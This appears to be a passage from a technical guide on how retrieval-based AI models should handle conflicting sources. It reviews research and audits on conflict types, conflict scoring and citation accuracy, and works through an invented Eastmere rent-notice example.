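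Whether a model should defer to a document over its own beliefs depends largely on what the user is asking. If the user asks what notice period a contract requires, the model should answer from the contract, however unusual the period seems. If the user asks whether a dose of medicine is safe, a leaflet is only evidence to weigh against what the model knows. Even when the answer must come from the document, the model can mention a conflict. If asked what dose a leaflet gives, it can report the dose and add that it looks ten times too high.

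Luo and colleagues observe that only developers can currently set the default, and that users can change it only through improvised prompts. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that such prompts work well on some closed models and much less well on open-weight ones. An operator who tells a model to answer only from the documents should therefore add a separate instruction to report when a document contradicts the model's own knowledge, and then test whether the model follows it by using a few deliberately altered documents.

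## Answering when sources disagree

The earlier checks settle many disagreements before the model writes anything, because they remove expired rules and merge copies with their originals. When sources still disagree, the model can give one answer, give one answer with its date and issuer, present the sides of the dispute, search further, or decline to answer.

Suppose a tenant in the invented town of Eastmere asks on 1 December 2026 how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. The search returns four passages.

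| Passage | Notice period | Issuer | Date shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 days, for notices given from 1 March 2026 | Town council | Adopted 12 January 2026 |
| B | 60 days | Town council | Adopted 3 June 2019 |
| C | 60 days, in the same words as B | A letting agent | Updated 8 June 2026 |
| D | "Only 30 days now" | Unsigned forum post | 20 October 2026 |

A model that reports three rival figures would be describing the search results accurately, but it would leave the tenant no wiser.

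### Matching the answer to the disagreement

Sources disagree for different reasons, and each reason calls for a different answer. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe five situations and the response they expect in each.

| Situation | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | One page dates the Titanic's departure to 10 April 1912, another to April 1912 | Answer directly, without hedging |
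| Complementary information | One airport is the largest by area, another the busiest by passengers | Combine the answers without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Pages differ on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Describe the dispute and summarise each view neutrally |
| Outdated information | Pages count 35, 37 or 38 countries that recognise same-sex marriage | Give the current figure and, optionally, mention the older ones |
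| Misinformation | One page has the wrong release date for a television series | Ignore it and answer from reliable sources |

The researchers distinguish complementary information from a real conflict by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers. Judging this often requires more text than a search result shows. Short extracts about when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history. A model should therefore read beyond the extracts before it reports a conflict.

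Models can also miss that two different answers are both correct under different conditions. For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations.

When sources disagree on a matter of opinion, such as whether unlimited holiday is good for employees, a neutral summary works well. But when a large trial and a small one disagree about a drug, giving them equal space would misrepresent the evidence. The model should present both results and explain why one deserves more weight.

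The scheme doesn't cover searching further or declining, and Cattan and colleagues removed 18 questions for which the search had found nothing relevant. Searching further makes sense when a particular document, such as the council's register of ordinances, would probably settle the matter. If that search fails, the model can answer the part it has evidence for. If no source is fit to use for any part of the question, the model should decline and tell the user what is missing and who would know.

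### What changed when models knew the type

Cattan and colleagues tested five models on 458 questions, each with about nine Google results. Two annotators labelled the type of conflict in each set and a third reviewed the labels. With an ordinary prompt, the models responded in the expected way 59% to 68% of the time. When there was a correct answer, they included it 87% to 92% of the time, so the usual fault was how they presented it.

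When the researchers told the models the correct type, the share of fitting responses rose to between 88% and 91%, an average gain of 24 percentage points. A real system has to identify the type itself, which the models did correctly only 53% to 65% of the time. Having a model predict the type first and then answer raised the share of fitting responses by 9 points on average. Doing both in one step raised it by 6.8 points, calculated from the individual results, though the paper's text gives 5.5.

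The table shows the share of fitting responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on.

| Situation | Ordinary prompt | Model predicts the type first | Correct type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

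Information about the type of disagreement helped most with disputes of opinion, where the model mainly had to change how it presented the answer. It helped least with outdated and false information, perhaps because the model still has to identify which source is outdated. To do that, it needs the dates and issuers established in the earlier checks. Only five cases involved misinformation, so the result for this combined category is almost entirely about outdated pages.

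The researchers also read 40 unsuitable responses by the same model. In these, it often gave only one view or clearly favoured one on disputed questions, and often hedged on questions with a single right answer. A general instruction to be more cautious would therefore reduce the one-sided answers but make the hedging worse. Asking the model to look for conflicts had a similar drawback, since it did slightly worse when there were none.

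Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged all the responses, including its own, and agreed with people on 89 of a sample of 100. Scores near 90% may therefore be about as high as this test can measure. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may choose the right kind of answer more often.

### Scoring conflicts the answer leaves out

Operators also need a way to find answers that hide a disagreement between sources. Many fact-checking tools accept a claim if any retrieved document supports it, even when another contradicts it. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that considers each document separately.

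1. A model splits the answer into small factual claims.
2. It compares every claim with every document and labels the document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant.
3. The program counts the claims that have documents on both sides.

The first score, CS-C, is the share of claims with documents on both sides. The second, CS-R, reflects how the documents divide. For each claim, the program calculates

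contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

and CS-R is the average over all claims. Lower scores are meant to be better. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so a sentence that acknowledges both sides gets a lower score than one that picks a side.

The labelling works well. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly decided whether a claim had documents on both sides for 93% of 2,293 test items. The researchers examined 50 of the apparent errors and found that 28 were mistakes in the test's own labels. The method is slow, though, because it compares every claim with every document.

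Liu and colleagues then gave three models conflicting documents on 100 disputed subjects and asked for short reports. About half of the claims in the reports were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and mention conflicts lowered GPT-5.4-Mini's CS-C only from 0.513 to 0.502, and raised Qwen3-32B's from 0.539 to 0.558. These scores may overstate the problem. If a report attributes one figure to a ministry and another to a union, the program may split the sentence into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicts, even though the report shows that the sources disagree.

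### Why equal treatment of documents misleads

ConflictScore gives every document the same weight. It produces the following results for the four Eastmere passages, using the labels a careful reader would probably choose.

| Claim in the answer | Supporting | Contradicting | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notice period is 90 days | A | B, C, D | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| The notice period is 60 days | B, C | A, D | 2/4 = 0.50 |
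| It is 90 days for notices from 1 March 2026 and was 60 days before | A, B, C | D | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The outdated answer scores better than the current one because the letting agent's copy counts as a second source. The full answer scores best, but only if the program keeps it as one claim. The forum post also counts against all three answers, as if an anonymous user had the same authority as the council.

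The same weakness appeared when Liu and colleagues used the scores to correct answers. They gave models search results for questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, then showed the models the conflicts in their first answers and let them answer again. Accuracy rose for all four models, for example from 82.60% to 85.03% for gpt-oss-20b. But one model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, not chewing it, then switched to the wrong answer because several documents that looked authoritative described chewing as illegal.

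The researchers first tried having gpt-oss-20b assess how trustworthy the documents were before it answered again. Accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%, or about one more right answer in 600. This is weak evidence against using authority, because a general rating of trustworthiness doesn't establish who decides the matter in question. Models also only partly apply their own ratings, as Ashkinaze's team found with news sites. It would be better to remove expired documents and group copies before calculating the score.

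### Should the newest source win?

Wang and colleagues built ConflictRAG to resolve conflicts before the model answers, with a separate rule for each of three types.

- For factual conflicts, a model scores each document on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and agreement with the others. The criteria on which the documents differ most count most, and the document with the best combined result wins.
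- For conflicts over time, the newest document takes priority, and the answer mentions how the information has changed.
- For conflicts of opinion, the answer presents every view and attributes it.

The factual rule chose the right source in 82.7% of cases, compared with 78.3% when a model chose directly. The rule gave the most weight to authority and recency. But if the documents differ mainly in relevance, relevance decides the outcome, even if it has little to do with which document is right.

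The researchers tested the system on 500 questions, 375 of them with conflicts that GPT-4o had inserted. It answered 73.8% correctly for factual conflicts, 72.1% for conflicts over time and 60.4% for conflicts of opinion. When the researchers stopped classifying conflicts and treated them all as factual, overall accuracy fell from 71.4% to 63.5%. This supports using different rules for different types of conflict, but the results don't show how well the rule for conflicts over time works when the newest document is wrong.

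The Eastmere passages are such a case. If the system ranks them by the dates they show, the forum post comes first and the system tells the tenant 30 days. If it leaves out the unsigned post, the letting agent's page, updated in June, comes first and the answer is 60 days. Ranking by date selects the council's current ordinance only after the system has removed both. Even then, it would give the wrong answer about a notice served in February 2026, when the council had adopted the new ordinance but the old one still applied.

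A safer rule than always preferring the newest source is to prefer a newer document only if its issuer has the power to replace the older one and the change had taken effect by the date in question. In one of the researchers' examples, a 2020 guideline on vitamin D revises one from 2010. Choosing the newest source works there if the body that issued the 2020 guideline was entitled to revise the earlier one.

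### Citations as part of the answer

When sources disagree, readers need citations to see why the model chose one source over another. A citation should lead to the authoritative copy, give the date the rule took effect or the figure was measured, and show which claim it supports. A list of links at the end of an answer doesn't reliably do any of these things.

In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes the test. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and URL, making 1,600 queries in total. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article in the first three results.

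The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. Some tools cited copies on Yahoo News or AOL instead of the publisher's own page, even when the publisher had a licensing deal with the AI company. Across 200 queries, 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages.

ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers, and it never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. The researchers ran each query once, and some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers. A blocked tool can't be expected to find the article, but it could still have declined to answer.

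For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 complete answers to questions about the news. The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave these answers in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

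| Significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants had them in 15% to 24%. In one answer about Elon Musk, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact and linked to a newspaper's video that contained none of the information. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. Many of the questions had clear answers, so a low refusal rate is not a fault in itself, but it means the assistants rarely declined because the evidence was poor. In the forced-choice tests by Schuster and colleagues, most models also rarely chose "Can't be answered".

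The journalists worked for the broadcasters whose material the assistants had been asked to use, so they knew the material well but also had a stake in how the assistants treated it. In the BBC's assessments alone, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures in July 2026.

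### What the 2026 audits add

Two audits from 2026 used different designs, so their figures can't show how far citations have improved. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots in February on 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports. Four got more than 90% right. In a later check without answer options, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower on average across the six.

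The remaining errors came mostly from the search. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, attributes 32.7% of the errors to answers based on a related source with different facts. One question asked what share of the world's merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10% to 12%. The researchers counted this as wrong because they had based the questions on the BBC reports. Whichever figure is right, a user who saw only "10%" could not have known that the sources disagreed. Naming the industry site would at least have shown where the figure came from.

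Sometimes the question itself conflicts with the sources. When Suzgun and colleagues added a false detail to questions, the accuracy of four leading chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. A model therefore has to both correct the premise and answer the corrected question.

In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) tested whether chatbots credit the journalism they use by asking four chatbots with web search about 140 Canadian news articles. The answers linked to a Canadian news site 52% of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time. When the researchers asked for sources, the naming rate rose to between 74% and 97%, depending on the model. An operator can evidently get much better attribution by asking for it, though the researchers did not establish whether the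 named source supported each claim.

### The Eastmere answer

A model that skipped the checks might answer the tenant like this, with a link to the letting agent's page:

> Most sources give a notice period of 60 days, but some mention 90 or 30. You may want to check with your local authority.

Before writing a better answer, the model would open the council's register, because the forum post claims a recent change that passage A could not mention. Suppose the register lists no later ordinance. The model could then write:

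> Your landlord must give you 90 days' notice of a rent increase. Eastmere town council's ordinance of 12 January 2026 set this period for notices given from 1 March 2026, and as of 1 December the council's register listed no later change. If you received your notice before 1 March, the period was 60 days. Some letting agents' websites still show the old figure.

The second sentence would link to the ordinance in the council's register, and the third to the 2019 version. Each difference between the two answers comes from a specific check.

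| Difference | Check behind it |
|---|---|
| The answer is 90 days instead of "most give 60" | Currency: passage A replaced passage B on 1 March 2026 |
| The 60-day period applies only to earlier notices | Currency: passage B remains valid for its own period |
| Two passages no longer make a majority | Repetition: passage C copies passage B |
| The link leads to the council, not the letting agent | Provenance and authority: the council sets the period and keeps the official text |
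| The 30-day claim is missing | Authority and a further search: nobody signed it, and the register does not support it |
| The answer doesn't begin with "Sources disagree" | Type of conflict: the 60-day figure is outdated, so there is no real dispute |

If the model's training ended before 2026, its answer without the sources might also have been 60 days. That would not be a reason to hedge, because the council changed the rule after the training ended.

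The model should answer differently if the evidence or the question changes. If the search had missed passage A and the register were offline, the model should give 60 days as the council's 2019 rule, say that it could not confirm whether the rule still applies, and direct the tenant to the council. If it had found only the forum post, it should decline to give a figure. If the tenant asked whether 90 days is fair to landlords, the ordinance could not answer that, so the model should present the arguments of tenants and landlords and say who makes each one.
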